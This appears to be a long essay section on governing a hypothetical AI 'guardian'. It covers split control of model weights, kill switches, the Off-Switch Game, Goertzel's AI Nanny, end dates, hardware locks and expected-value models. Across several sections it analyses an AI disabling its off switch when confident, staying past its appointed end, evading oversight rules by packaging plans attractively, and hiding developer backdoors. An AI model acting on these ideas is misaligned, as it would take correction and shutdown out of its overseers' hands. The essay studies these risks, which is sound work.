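The most important rule concerns the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Six of the nine must therefore agree to start the system, so any four can keep it locked by withholding consent. If the project needed fresh consent every month, four founding governments could end the AI's operation by doing nothing. On the independent figures above, four founders have a 0.8% chance of stopping it wrongly and a 2.5% chance of failing to stop it when they should.

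Monthly consent works only if the weights become unreadable again at the end of each month. If the Americans, or the AI itself, secretly kept one decrypted copy, withholding the keys would achieve nothing. The rule therefore gives the other members good protection until the first decryption and less reliable protection afterwards.

In the summary of his proposal, MacAskill requires major decisions to have both two thirds of the votes by share and the agreement of six founders. The treaty text requires only the two thirds. The United States, with 52%, could reach that even if all eight other founders objected, provided that countries that joined later had bought enough shares and voted with it. Neither version of the rule applies to the kill switches. Stopping the computers, unlocking the weights and setting policy are therefore three separate powers, and a founder might have real influence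 over one and hardly any over another.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, where the government could secretly disconnect a switch. The other half would be in other founding countries. They could revoke the guardian without special technology by cutting the electricity to their half, as long as the American half couldn't run the system alone.

The nine governments are also far from independent. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence, which is one reason MacAskill chose them. A spy who compromised that network might get five parts of the key at once and need only one more. And if the project became a guardian with weapons outside its data centres, a kill switch would stop its computers but might not disarm it.

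### An AI guardian and its off switch

If the guardian is an AI, the founders might hope to choose a system whose goals include keeping people able to switch it off. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to design around this problem, but their approach could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

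*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different solution. It models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

Suppose a guardian AI has to decide whether to stay for another century. It thinks there is a 70% chance that staying is worth +10 to humanity and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Leaving is worth 0. If the AI disables its off switch and stays, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it lets people decide, and they always judge correctly, they will keep it when staying is good and switch it off when staying is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The AI does much better by leaving the switch alone, because people's decision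 depends on whether staying is good, which the AI doesn't know.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the robot is certain about the action, it gains nothing by waiting, and it will wait only if the human can be relied on to choose correctly. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

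People who control a guardian would be better judges than a toddler, but they would still make mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, whether or not staying is good, letting them decide is worth 7 − 13e in the example, and the AI should accept the switch if e is below about 46%. If the AI becomes 99% sure that staying is good, staying regardless is worth 9.7 and letting people decide is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should accept the switch only if people are wrong less than about 2% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too sure of what people want, and knows they are irrational, has less reason to let them switch it off.

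The founders can't simply make the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes a system less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A guardian that was very unsure what people wanted might be unsure whether to stop a probe.

The key-holders' reliability matters here too. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any century that ending the guardian is right. If three independent keys are enough, a revocation has only about a 16% chance of being justified. If six are needed, the chance rises to about 99%, but a correlation of 0.1 between the holders lowers it to about 42%. A guardian that trusted revocations exactly as much as they deserved might well ignore a three-key order, so requiring more keys can make the guardian more willing to obey as well as harder to attack.

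The 2016 model is early and very simple, with a single decision and a single human. It also assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit that human, whereas founders would have to find a way to give an AI this goal and check that they had succeeded. Billions of people who disagree about values also don't have one set of preferences for the AI to discover.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation of their model, which is that the robot can learn what is good only from the human's decision. If it could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. This limitation is especially serious for a reflection guardian, which would have thousands of years of public debate to learn from. The guardian would probably defer most readily at the beginning, when it knew least, and become harder to switch off as it grew more confident in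 its own reading of the debate.

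## Fixing the guardian's end in advance

Before the guardian has any power, its founders could decide how it will end, rather than rely on a revoker. Legislatures do something similar with sunset clauses, which make a law lapse on a stated date.

The founders could set a date for the guardian to end, such as the two-hundredth anniversary of the founding, or a condition, such as broad agreement on how to settle other stars. Either would depend on the guardian keeping its word. If the founders didn't want to rely on that, they could add a mechanism that nobody can stop, for instance by building the guardian from parts that wear out after two hundred years and destroying the means of making more.

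### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Goertzel drew up the most explicit plan of this kind in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argued that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch. He thought a protective AI would be much easier to build than one that could be trusted to transform the world for the better. He also thought very long restraints on technology were undesirable, so the protection had to be temporary.

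His Nanny is an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It has access to surveillance systems all over the world, commands a huge number of robots, and is connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the controls of buildings. Its programmed goals require it to:

- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
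- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food and housing;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- avoid changing its goals, or changing its own intelligence quickly;
- avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand;
- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misreading its goals.

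Goertzel calls the sketch highly simplified and the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. The Nanny would do far more than a reflection guardian, which has no mandate to cure diseases, but both are meant to protect people while they work out what they want. Goertzel chose the name because a nanny goes away when the children have grown up.

After 200 years, however, the Nanny's power passes to a more intelligent AI, which would be even harder to remove. If the successor turned out to be a mistake, the Nanny could no longer stop it. The handover is therefore at least as irreversible as the founding, although people would have had two centuries to prepare for it.

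If nobody knows how to build a good successor by the set date, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. If people know how after only twenty years, he says they can wait the other 180, since life under a good Nanny would be pleasant, though his wording, "within 200 years", would allow an earlier handover. He replies only "Oops" to the possibility that someone spots a fatal flaw in the whole approach shortly after the launch and nobody can undo it.

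He doesn't explain what the Nanny should do if a strong majority opposes the handover in year 200. Its goals include both carrying out the handover and not doing what most people oppose. If it follows the majority, public opinion can postpone the handover indefinitely, but if it keeps to the date, it gives the world to a machine that most people don't want.

A small change to the goals would also make the Nanny permanent. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, lists three versions, in which the delay lasts for a set time, until certain conditions hold, or forever. Goertzel's journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers both temporary and permanent versions. All of these versions could use the same surveillance and robots.

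### Preparing the successor

The Nanny has to suppress dangerous technology for 200 years and then give way to a technology more dangerous than any it has suppressed. *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes extracts from Goertzel's essay. In the comments, jimrandomh pointed out that somebody would have to research the successor and build prototypes. Carl Shulman replied that the ban was probably meant for unauthorised or unsupervised work.

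That answers the objection as a matter of wording, but the supervision would be difficult. Goertzel thinks the Nanny could spot dangerous projects because it would be like an intelligent person watching a room full of chimpanzees. But when it inspected a prototype of its successor, it would be the less intelligent of the two. It would also have to decide who was allowed to do the research, and the chosen team would be well placed to take over when the Nanny left.

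The AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would need most of what a safe superintelligence needs. Someone would have to give it goals that remained good when a very capable system pursued them worldwide. If people could do that, they might not need 200 years to work out how to build its successor.

Goertzel thinks the Nanny avoids the hardest part of the problem, keeping a system's goals stable while it repeatedly redesigns itself. Jimrandomh agreed that limiting an AI's intelligence was a good safeguard, but only for a short period of testing. Even an AI that never modified itself could drift, because the world would change and so would the definitions the AI used to interpret it. The AI could also get round the rule about majority opposition by presenting its plans attractively or dividing an objectionable plan into harmless-looking pieces.

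Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection is weaker against a reflection guardian than against Goertzel's Nanny. The Nanny mainly gives people time to solve a technical problem, which its builders may already have largely solved. A reflection guardian gives people time to decide what they value, which could still take them centuries after they had solved every technical problem.

### A date set too early or too late

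Suppose the charter ends the guardian after 200 years. If somebody can change the date, anyone who wants the guardian to stay will try to get it changed. Richard Kennaway, another reader in the discussion that Althaus started, compared the Nanny with British income tax, which Robert Peel introduced in 1842 as a temporary measure. The tax expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. Parliament may be right to do so, but the expiry date doesn't decide whether the tax continues.

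If nobody can change the guardian's end date, the people who know least have made an irreversible decision for everyone after them, and have made it before the reflection, just as they would by founding a guardian with no end date. As with Ross's unwritten rule about constitutions, the one thing people can't change may be the thing they most need to change.

Suppose reflection needs 300 years and the guardian leaves after 200. People have agreed how to share out the nearby stars but are still arguing about whether digital minds can suffer, and anyone may now launch a probe that fills a star system with such minds. Using the earlier figures, with a hundred groups able to launch probes, there is about a 99% chance that nobody launches during the remaining hundred years. But these groups have known the date of the guardian's departure for two centuries. If that raises each group's chance of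 launching from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, the chance that nobody launches falls to about 37%.

If reflection needs 200 years and the guardian stays for 300, the problem looks less serious, because the guardian can permit whatever reflection has approved, and people could start settling the stars in year 201. But they would still live for a century under an authority they no longer needed. That would give the guardian more time to gather strength or drift from its goals, and people more time to forget how to manage without it.

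A late date therefore seems safer than an early one, provided that the guardian actually leaves. But estimates of the time needed for reflection run from centuries to a million years. Suppose the founders spread their uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale from a hundred years to a million. The chance that a term of *D* years is long enough is then log₁₀(*D*/100) ÷ 4. For a term of 200 years, this is about 7.5%. Raising it to 90% would take a term of about 398,000 years. Yet there would be an even chance that reflection finished within 10,000 years, leaving the guardian in place for at least another 388,000.

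The founders could compromise by allowing extensions that get shorter each time. A vote in year 200 might add up to 100 years, the next vote up to 50, the one after that up to 25, and so on. The guardian could never last beyond year 400, however often people voted to extend it, because 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 + … never exceeds 400. If reflection needed 300 years, one extension would be enough. The charter would permanently fix only the outer limit, which is a smaller commitment than a fixed end date. But a reflection that needed 500 years would still end too early.

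All this assumes that the guardian respects the charter. According to Roman tradition, the city suspended its ordinary offices in 451 BC and gave ten men, the decemvirs, supreme power for a year to write down the laws. They produced ten tables of law and stepped down. A second board took over to finish the work, and when its term ran out in 449 it stayed in power without holding elections. In Livy's account, the decemvirs said they would not give up their command until the laws they had been chosen to write were passed. They resigned after the army and the common people walked out of the city.

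Livy wrote more than four hundred years later, few records survived from the period, and some modern historians doubt that there was a second board, but the story is still a useful illustration. The decemvirs had both an end date and a task, and they used the unfinished task as an excuse to ignore the date. They gave up power because Rome couldn't manage without the people who had walked out, but a guardian with robot soldiers might be able to manage without such people.

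### Conditions and the people who certify them

If the guardian's authority ends when a condition is met, its founders don't have to guess how long reflection will take. The obvious condition is agreement. But, as Hanson feared, a minority could then keep the guardian for ever by refusing to agree, and even thoughtful people may never all agree.

Supporters of a long reflection have therefore suggested measuring how much people still change their minds in response to new information and other people's arguments. There is a reason to continue the reflection while many people still do, but once hardly anyone does, further debate may achieve little, even if people still disagree.

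The founders might, for example, require that a new panel of 10,000 people hear the best arguments against their own views each year. The guardian would end once fewer than 1% of the panel had changed their minds in each of fifty consecutive years. A low figure could mean that people had considered everything, but it could also mean that they had stopped listening or had all grown up with the same assumptions. A scientific discovery in the fifty-first year might also restart the debate after the guardian had ended.

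People could also manipulate the result. Anyone who wanted the guardian to stay would need only a hundred panel members to pretend to change their minds once every fifty years. Chance alone might also keep the guardian in place. If the true figure were 0.8% throughout, random variation between panels would more likely than not push the result to 1% or above at least once in fifty years. A fifty-year average would reduce both problems, but it would not stop people who wanted the guardian gone from lying about having made up their minds.

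The more closely a condition matches the purpose of the reflection, the more judgement it takes to decide whether it holds. Everyone could see whether a million people were living on Mars, but that would reveal very little about whether humanity had finished reflecting. "People have considered the main arguments fairly" is much closer to what the founders care about, but much harder to verify.

If the guardian makes that judgement, it decides when its own authority ends. If a court or an assembly makes it, that body becomes a revoker, with a revoker's problems of capture and enforcement. Its power is narrower than an ordinary revoker's, since it should only answer a question of fact. But a false answer would end the guardian as effectively as an open decision to abolish it.

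A draft treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all intellectual tasks, leaves a similar judgement to governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts the development of such systems, potentially for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Their halt would last until developing AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four possible conditions for lifting it:

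- researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment;
- there is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls exist against misuse and proliferation;
- a cautious development project is running under global monitoring.

World leaders might add others, such as dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate.

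Anyone can check how many years a track record covers, but researchers would have built the record on systems too weak to take over the world. Scher and colleagues warn that there would be only one chance to find out whether a method still works on a system that could. Experts can therefore agree that the condition holds and still be wrong. The global project, like the supervised research that Shulman had in mind for the Nanny, allows somebody to build the dangerous technology before the ban ends.

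The draft articles don't end the agreement automatically when these conditions are met. They give it unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. An amendment needs the consensus of an Executive Council, which, according to MIRI's *Summary*, may never have any members except the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the restrictions in force by refusing to amend them. Other countries could attend the reviews and recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt any.

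An agreement with no end date may not last long. As Scher and colleagues point out, the United States and the Soviet Union set no end date for their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019. The treaty ended because one side could leave, which a guardian can't allow.

The founders could specify a fallback in case people never agree. The charter might divide the resources of space between groups by a formula, or give control to whichever coalition won under an agreed voting system. This would prevent deadlock from extending the guardian's rule. South Africa's interim constitution dealt with deadlock in a similar way, by providing for a referendum and a new election.

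But the fallback would influence the debate from the first day. Suppose three groups would each receive a third of the resources if the talks failed. A group offered only a quarter in a settlement could refuse it and wait. A settlement is therefore unlikely to give any group much less than a third, unless that group comes to think it deserves less. The founders would thus have roughly set the shares before anyone had reflected on them. The founders would also need someone to enforce the division after the guardian had gone, because otherwise the strongest group could take everything. Anyone strong enough to prevent that would be another guardian.

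### Preparing for the last day

When everyone knows the date the guardian will end, they can prepare for it. A group that wants to claim distant stars will build its probes in year 199 and launch them the day the guardian's authority ends. Others who would rather wait will build probes too, for fear of arriving second. If the guardian banned building probes, people would build probe factories instead, and if it banned the factories, they would train the engineers.

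The longer the guardian blocks an act while knowledge advances, the easier the act will be to carry out when the guardian leaves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third each year. If that continued for ten years under a guardian that restricted only large training runs, training the same system would take about 59,000 times less computation at the end than at the beginning. A project that once needed a huge data centre might need only a few ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well, partly for this reason. A reflection guardian that did the same would restrict some of the learning that reflection needs.

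These preparations would give even a conscientious guardian a reason to stay. Suppose the guardian can ignore the date, and all the groups waiting to launch act as a single rival. The rival gives up 1 unit to prepare and gets 10 if the guardian leaves, but nothing if it stays. If the guardian leaves, the risk of disaster is 2% when the rival hasn't prepared and 20% when it has. If the guardian stays, there is a 5% risk that it makes a disastrous mistake or never leaves.

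The rival will prepare only if it expects the guardian to leave, and the guardian can safely leave only if the rival hasn't prepared. Neither side's choice stays predictable once both think this through. If they must choose without seeing each other's choice, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. The rival prepares with probability one in six, which makes the risk from leaving exactly 5%. The guardian leaves with probability one in ten, which means the rival does equally well on average whether or not it prepares. If the prize were worth 1,000 units, the guardian would leave only one time in a thousand.

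An unstoppable mechanism would make the guardian leave every time. The rival would then always prepare, and the risk of disaster would be 20%.

Inspections might help. A guardian that could see the preparations could promise to leave only if nobody had made any, so the rival would gain nothing by preparing. But any group that wanted the guardian to stay could keep it in office by openly building one probe.

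Or founders could hide the date from everyone, including the guardian, by holding a public lottery each year with a 0.5% chance of ending its rule, which gives an average term of 200 years. Suppose the rival loses 0.1 units a year by staying ready for a launch worth 10. If it knew the date, it would need to be ready only at the end. With the lottery, a year's readiness brings an expected gain of only 0.05, which is less than the rival loses by staying ready. But the end date would not depend on how the reflection is going. The guardian has a 22% chance of ending within fifty years and about a 5% chance of still being there after 600.

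MIRI's draft deals with a smaller version of the problem, the departure of one country. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, the remaining members may still use force to stop it from developing superintelligence. These terms remove much of the advantage of leaving, but there may be nobody left to enforce them if the guardian itself dissolves.

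### A promise that an AI can't break

Human founders can't credibly promise what their successors will do in two hundred years. An AI might be able to keep the same goals for that long, using the same methods that would let an institution make itself permanent. Goertzel relies on this stability. He thinks "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology, and he sees no reason why a system designed to pursue certain goals would automatically abandon them for selfish ones.

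Even if he is right, other people need grounds for believing that the AI will leave. An AI that intends to leave in year 200 and one that intends to stay might behave identically for 199 years, so a good record proves little. Inspectors would have to understand the AI's internal workings well enough to tell the difference, and to find any secret instruction to obey its developers. Goertzel thinks developers would hesitate to add such an instruction because others might capture and torture them for the password. That fear is a poor safeguard, since people could suspect and torture honest developers too. His other suggestion, an open and international development process, is better because rivals could check the system before it had power.

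The founders could also put a physical limit on the guardian's computers. Scher and colleagues suggest discouraging countries from withdrawing by using AI chips with hardware locks that need several parties' approval to keep working. Founders could use the same locks to end a guardian. They would issue 200 years' worth of approvals in advance, then destroy the keys needed to issue more. When the approvals ran out, the computers would stop without needing the guardian's cooperation.

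However, a guardian that polices every chip factory is well placed to have a few chips made without locks. The founders could keep it away from the factories, but it would then have trouble stopping others from making forbidden chips. Someone planning to launch a probe could also look for a way to trigger the locks early.

A mechanism that did work would stop the guardian on the appointed day even if an uncontrolled AI had begun to spread the day before. The more reliable the mechanism, the harder it is to correct a date the founders chose badly. Suppose an AI guardian always leaves on the date, while a council of human guardians leaves on time in 80% of cases when the date is right and corrects it in half of cases when it is wrong. If the date has a 40% chance of being right, the AI has a 40% chance of leaving at the right time and the council has a 62% chance. The AI does better only if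 the date has more than about a 71% chance of being right.

This comparison treats all failures as equally bad, though a council that never leaves may do more harm than an AI that leaves a century early. Founders who worry most about permanence could reasonably prefer the AI even if its departure date is unreliable. They could also program it to stay in an emergency, but then it would have to judge what counted as one, and it might well mistake preparations for its departure for an emergency.

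## When an irreversible guardian would still be better than none

Founders may still have a good reason to create a guardian even if they can't eliminate the risk that it becomes permanent, because going without one can also have irreversible results. For example, once somebody has launched self-replicating probes, no guardian founded later can catch them. Waiting to learn more carries the same risk, since the probes may be launched in the meantime.

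People can also lose control of the future without any sudden disaster. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the spread of farming as an example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases, and most people would probably have voted against the change if they could have. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that results from competition and that almost nobody would have chosen, and he thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out the possibility.

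### Founding now or never

Let *e* be the chance of an irreversible disaster if there is never a guardian, *a* the chance that it happens despite one, and *k* the permanence risk. Suppose that a good outcome is worth 1, that a disaster and a guardian that never leaves are both worth 0, and that the two failures never happen together. Never founding is then worth 1 − *e* and founding now is worth 1 − *a* − *k*, so founding is better when

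*a* + *k* < *e*.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. If *e* is 30%, *a* is 5% and *k* is 20%, founding the guardian is worth 0.75 and never founding it is worth 0.70. The guardian cuts the risk of disaster by 25 percentage points, but the chance that it never leaves offsets 20 of them.

Counting a permanent guardian as a total loss may be too harsh. People might live well under it for millions of years, even if they never did some of the things they would have chosen after more thought. If the world of a permanent guardian is worth *K*, founding is worth 1 − *a* − *k*(1 − *K*), and the condition becomes

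*a* + *k*(1 − *K*) < *e*.

With *K* at 0.5, founders could accept a permanence risk of up to 50%. With *K* above about 0.74, they should create the guardian even if they are certain it will never leave unless a disaster comes first. But *K* can be negative, because life under a cruel guardian could be worse than no life at all. If the permanence risk is 20%, creating the guardian is the worse choice once *K* falls below −0.25.

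### When it pays to wait

Founders could also put the decision off and use the time to test revocation procedures or learn to inspect an AI guardian's goals. Suppose this would cut the permanence risk from *k* to *k*′, but there is a chance *h* that disaster strikes first. Waiting is then worth (1 − *h*)(1 − *a* − *k*′). Comparing this with 1 − *a* − *k* shows that waiting beats founding now when

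*k* − *k*′ > *h*(1 − *a* − *k*′).

The left side is the permanence risk that learning removes. The right side is what founders can expect to lose by being too late.

If it halves the permanence risk to 10%, waiting is worth about 0.78 when *h* is 8% and about 0.72 when *h* is 15%. The two choices are equally good when *h* is just under 12%. A danger of 0.5% a year reaches that level in 25 years, so waiting is the worse choice for founders who expect to need 50 years to halve the permanence risk.

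| Assumptions | Found now | Wait | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting halves *k*; *h* is 8%; *K* is 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Waiting halves *k*; *h* is 15%; *K* is 0 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Waiting leaves *k* at 20%; *h* is 8%; *K* is 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Waiting halves *k*; *h* is 8%; *K* is 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Waiting halves *k*; *h* is 8%; *K* is −1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

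Each option is best under some set of assumptions, none of them absurd. When a permanent guardian would be fairly harmless, there is less reason to spend time making it easier to remove. When a permanent guardian would be terrible, as in the last row, one with a 10% risk of becoming permanent would still be worth 0.75 if founders could create it immediately. The 8% risk of disaster during the wait lowers that to 0.69, just below the value of never founding one.

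Waiting may also increase the permanence risk. AI that can do all of an institution's essential work would make a guardian much harder to remove, so a guardian founded after such AI arrives could be more dangerous than one founded before. In that case *k*′ is higher than *k*, and founding now is always better than founding later. Founders gain by waiting only if they learn to control such institutions faster than technology makes them durable.

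On the other hand, founders who wait may discover that they don't need a guardian. Suppose they think the danger is equally likely to be 55% or 5%, and will know which by the end of the wait. If it is 55%, they create the guardian and get 0.75. If it is 5%, they don't, and get 0.95. Even with an 8% chance that disaster strikes first, waiting is worth about 0.78, although the permanence risk hasn't changed.

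### What the numbers leave out

Nobody can measure these probabilities. There has never been a guardian, so there is no record of how often guardians stay too long, and the danger without one depends largely on technologies that don't exist yet. Someone who puts the permanence risk at 26% instead of 20% should reach the opposite conclusion about founding a guardian, and no evidence now available could show either estimate to be wrong. The result therefore gives founders little guidance on whether to create one, though it helps them find out what they disagree about.

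They may well disagree about *K*. Suppose a permanent guardian confines everyone to the solar system for as long as the sun lasts, but people there are free and comfortable. Those who care mostly about how well people live might set *K* at 0.9, while those who think most of the future's value lies in the much larger number of people who could live around other stars might set it close to zero. The long reflection is meant to answer this sort of question, but founders have to assume an answer before it starts.

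The model also treats humanity as a single decision-maker. Suppose the permanence risk is 40% and a permanent guardian would protect its founders' way of life but not other people's. The founders might set *K* at 0.9 and find that *a* + *k*(1 − *K*) is 9%, well below the danger of 30%. Everyone else might set it at 0.1 and get 41%. Both calculations are correct, but only the founders decide whether to create the guardian. If the others object strongly enough to fight, *a* should include the risk of that war, which could be larger than all the other risks the guardian fails to prevent.

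### What could stop competition without a guardian

With the original numbers, a guardian leaves a total risk of 25%. An alternative that could never become permanent would do better even if it only cut the danger from 30% to 24%. It could be much less effective than a guardian at preventing disasters because it has no permanence risk to offset.

Assadi describes three conditions that could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are useful in competition but that almost nobody wants. States could coordinate strongly enough to prevent such practices. Or defence could become so much stronger than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and still survive. He finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions.

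Assadi's argument gives a lower limit on the problem's probability. Someone estimates the chance of no world government, then the chance of no strong coordination without one, then the chance of no strong defensive advantage without either, and multiplies the three. If each is 50%, the result is 12.5%. To get it below 1% with three equal chances, each condition would need at least about a 79% chance of holding if the ones before it fail. Assadi doesn't argue for particular figures. He wants to show how confident people have to be about the future to dismiss the problem.

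He defines an evolutionary future by the absence of choice, so it needn't be bad. But he gives examples that many people would dislike. In one, space settlers who use all their resources to make more settlers gradually outcompete those who don't. In another, which he takes from Bostrom, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them do their jobs.

A reflection guardian could prevent the first of these by blocking launches, but perhaps not the second, which, like the gradual changes Hanson describes, might involve no single act to block. Suppose the model's 30% danger consists of a 20% chance of a sudden disaster and, if that doesn't happen, a 12.5% chance of a ruinous evolutionary future. A guardian that prevented every sudden disaster but had no effect on competition would still leave *a* at 12.5%. With a permanence risk of 20%, the total would be 32.5%, so founding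 the guardian would be slightly worse than doing nothing.

Coordination without a central authority has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They watched one another and needed no outside power to enforce the rules. States have also coordinated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

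These arrangements don't block anything a participant can do secretly, or an outsider can do openly, before the others respond. If a fisher in Alanya cheats, the others can respond the next day and the fish will probably recover, but a probe launched by one state would already be gone even if the other states found out the next day.

Assadi hopes that technology will make agreements easier to trust. States might deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or reliable lie detectors might let leaders prove what they intend. States might also jointly build robots to enforce their agreements, though if no state could switch the robots off afterwards, they would have built a guardian. He also explains why such joint projects are hard to trust. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for a fictional nuclear disarmament inspection that looked honest to experts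 but contained a trick. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

If defence is strong enough, communities don't need to coordinate. Before ships could reach remote islands such as the Andamans, people there could keep hunting and gathering because farmers couldn't compete with them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies in the same way. Some futurists suggest that people could compete as hard as necessary until they are safe, and only then live by their own values.

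But strong defence doesn't stop a community from committing irreversible acts inside its own borders, such as creating a large population of minds that suffer. It also makes early claims permanent. If nobody can dislodge the first group to reach a star system, every group has a reason to hurry, which makes the period before the defences are complete more dangerous.

### Correcting people first

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) gives a reason to distrust anyone who might found a guardian. He thinks people are too flawed to build powerful AI, supervise it or serve as the model for its values, and that time to think won't fix this on its own. He says they have no moral theory without serious problems, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easily misled by flattery and plausible arguments. He proposes a long process of correcting these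 flaws before anyone builds extremely powerful technologies, but says it may fail.

If he is right, founders will tend to underestimate the permanence risk. A group that overrates its own judgement might estimate that risk at 10% when it is really 40%, and so create a guardian it would have rejected if it had used the correct figure in its own model.

Dai is hopeful because people have, rather mysteriously, made progress on such flaws over a very long time. He wants to preserve the conditions in which that happened and "not give anyone or anything the power to permanently derail such progress". This rules out a guardian that nobody can remove. But somebody also has to stop people from taking such power, for instance by building a superintelligent AI, and Dai doesn't say who. He mentions that people are bad at large-scale coordination only in a note on what his list of flaws leaves out. One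 reader replied that poor coordination was the main obstacle, because without coordination nobody could contain the risks for long enough to correct anything.

This gap is serious because the correction might be very slow. If the danger is 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through a thousand years without a disaster is less than 1%. Waiting only a few decades would be much safer but might hardly improve people's judgement. So if Dai is right, founding a guardian is more dangerous than it seemed, but that doesn't make it safe to go without one.

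In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied that he saw Dai's proposal and the long reflection as parts of the same thing. Contrary to a common impression, he had meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, because people don't have to accept the risk of building it when narrower, safer tools could help them think. He said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed a ban on all new technology, and that Hanson and others who objected to one were attacking a straw man. Only radical steps, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, would have to wait.

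Ord and Dai still disagree about whether security should come before reflection, as Ord proposes. Dai believes humanity can be secure only once the correction has largely finished, because until then people might end the process early out of overconfidence or get stuck with the wrong values. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He is also wary of giving the process a formal structure, which could itself become a trap, and points out that philosophy has made progress for three thousand years without one.

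Ord's confidence is easier to share about mistaken moral theories than about AI systems that escape control. A mistaken theory might take generations to spread, and people can argue against it the whole time. People might have no such opportunity with an escaped AI system, which is presumably why Ord wants the defences first. That again raises the question of how strong those defences must be and who controls them.

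Another reader asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe, and suspected that the answer was never. A third suggested the easier aim of letting people learn by trial and error, as they always have, provided that nobody makes a mistake too large to correct. But preventing such mistakes is almost exactly what a reflection guardian is for.

### Markets and democracy instead

Goldstein and Salib think that ordinary liberal institutions, meaning democratically governed markets, already provide much of what a long reflection promises. Liberal societies have debated what is valuable, and revised their answers, for centuries. Goldstein and Salib ask what new process supporters of a long reflection are proposing if this already counts as one. Ord's comments suggest that he wants something similar to continue, but with a delay on the most radical steps. The remaining disagreement is whether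 anyone should have the power to impose that delay.

Democracy is attractive here because it can correct mistakes. Voters can remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losing side accepts the result because it may win next time, so almost nothing is final. Goldstein and Salib think the ability to correct mistakes will matter more in the far future, when people will be less certain what to do and a bad ruler might live for thousands of years.

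They compare two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy. This has a 20% chance of success, and success would make the future worth 50% of the best that is physically possible, so the expected value is 10%. The second strategy keeps markets and democracy and is certain to achieve 45%. They prefer the second, and would still prefer it if it were certain to achieve only 15%.

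The example is a criticism of viatopia, which MacAskill formally defines as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. Only the seizure of power has any chance of reaching that threshold. Someone who cared only about the threshold might therefore choose the seizure of power, although it is worth less than a quarter as much as the alternative.

The example is weaker as an argument against a guardian. A guardian that works as intended leaves elections and markets in place, so a society under it could also achieve 45%. The example also treats the liberal strategy as certain to succeed, which assumes that *e* is zero. If an unguarded liberal society has a 30% chance of an irreversible disaster, its expected value falls to 31.5%, compared with about 34% with a guardian and the original numbers. If the chance is only 20%, its expected value is 36%, and it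 is better off without a guardian. The example therefore can't settle the dispute, which depends on how dangerous the future is for societies that rely on elections and courts.

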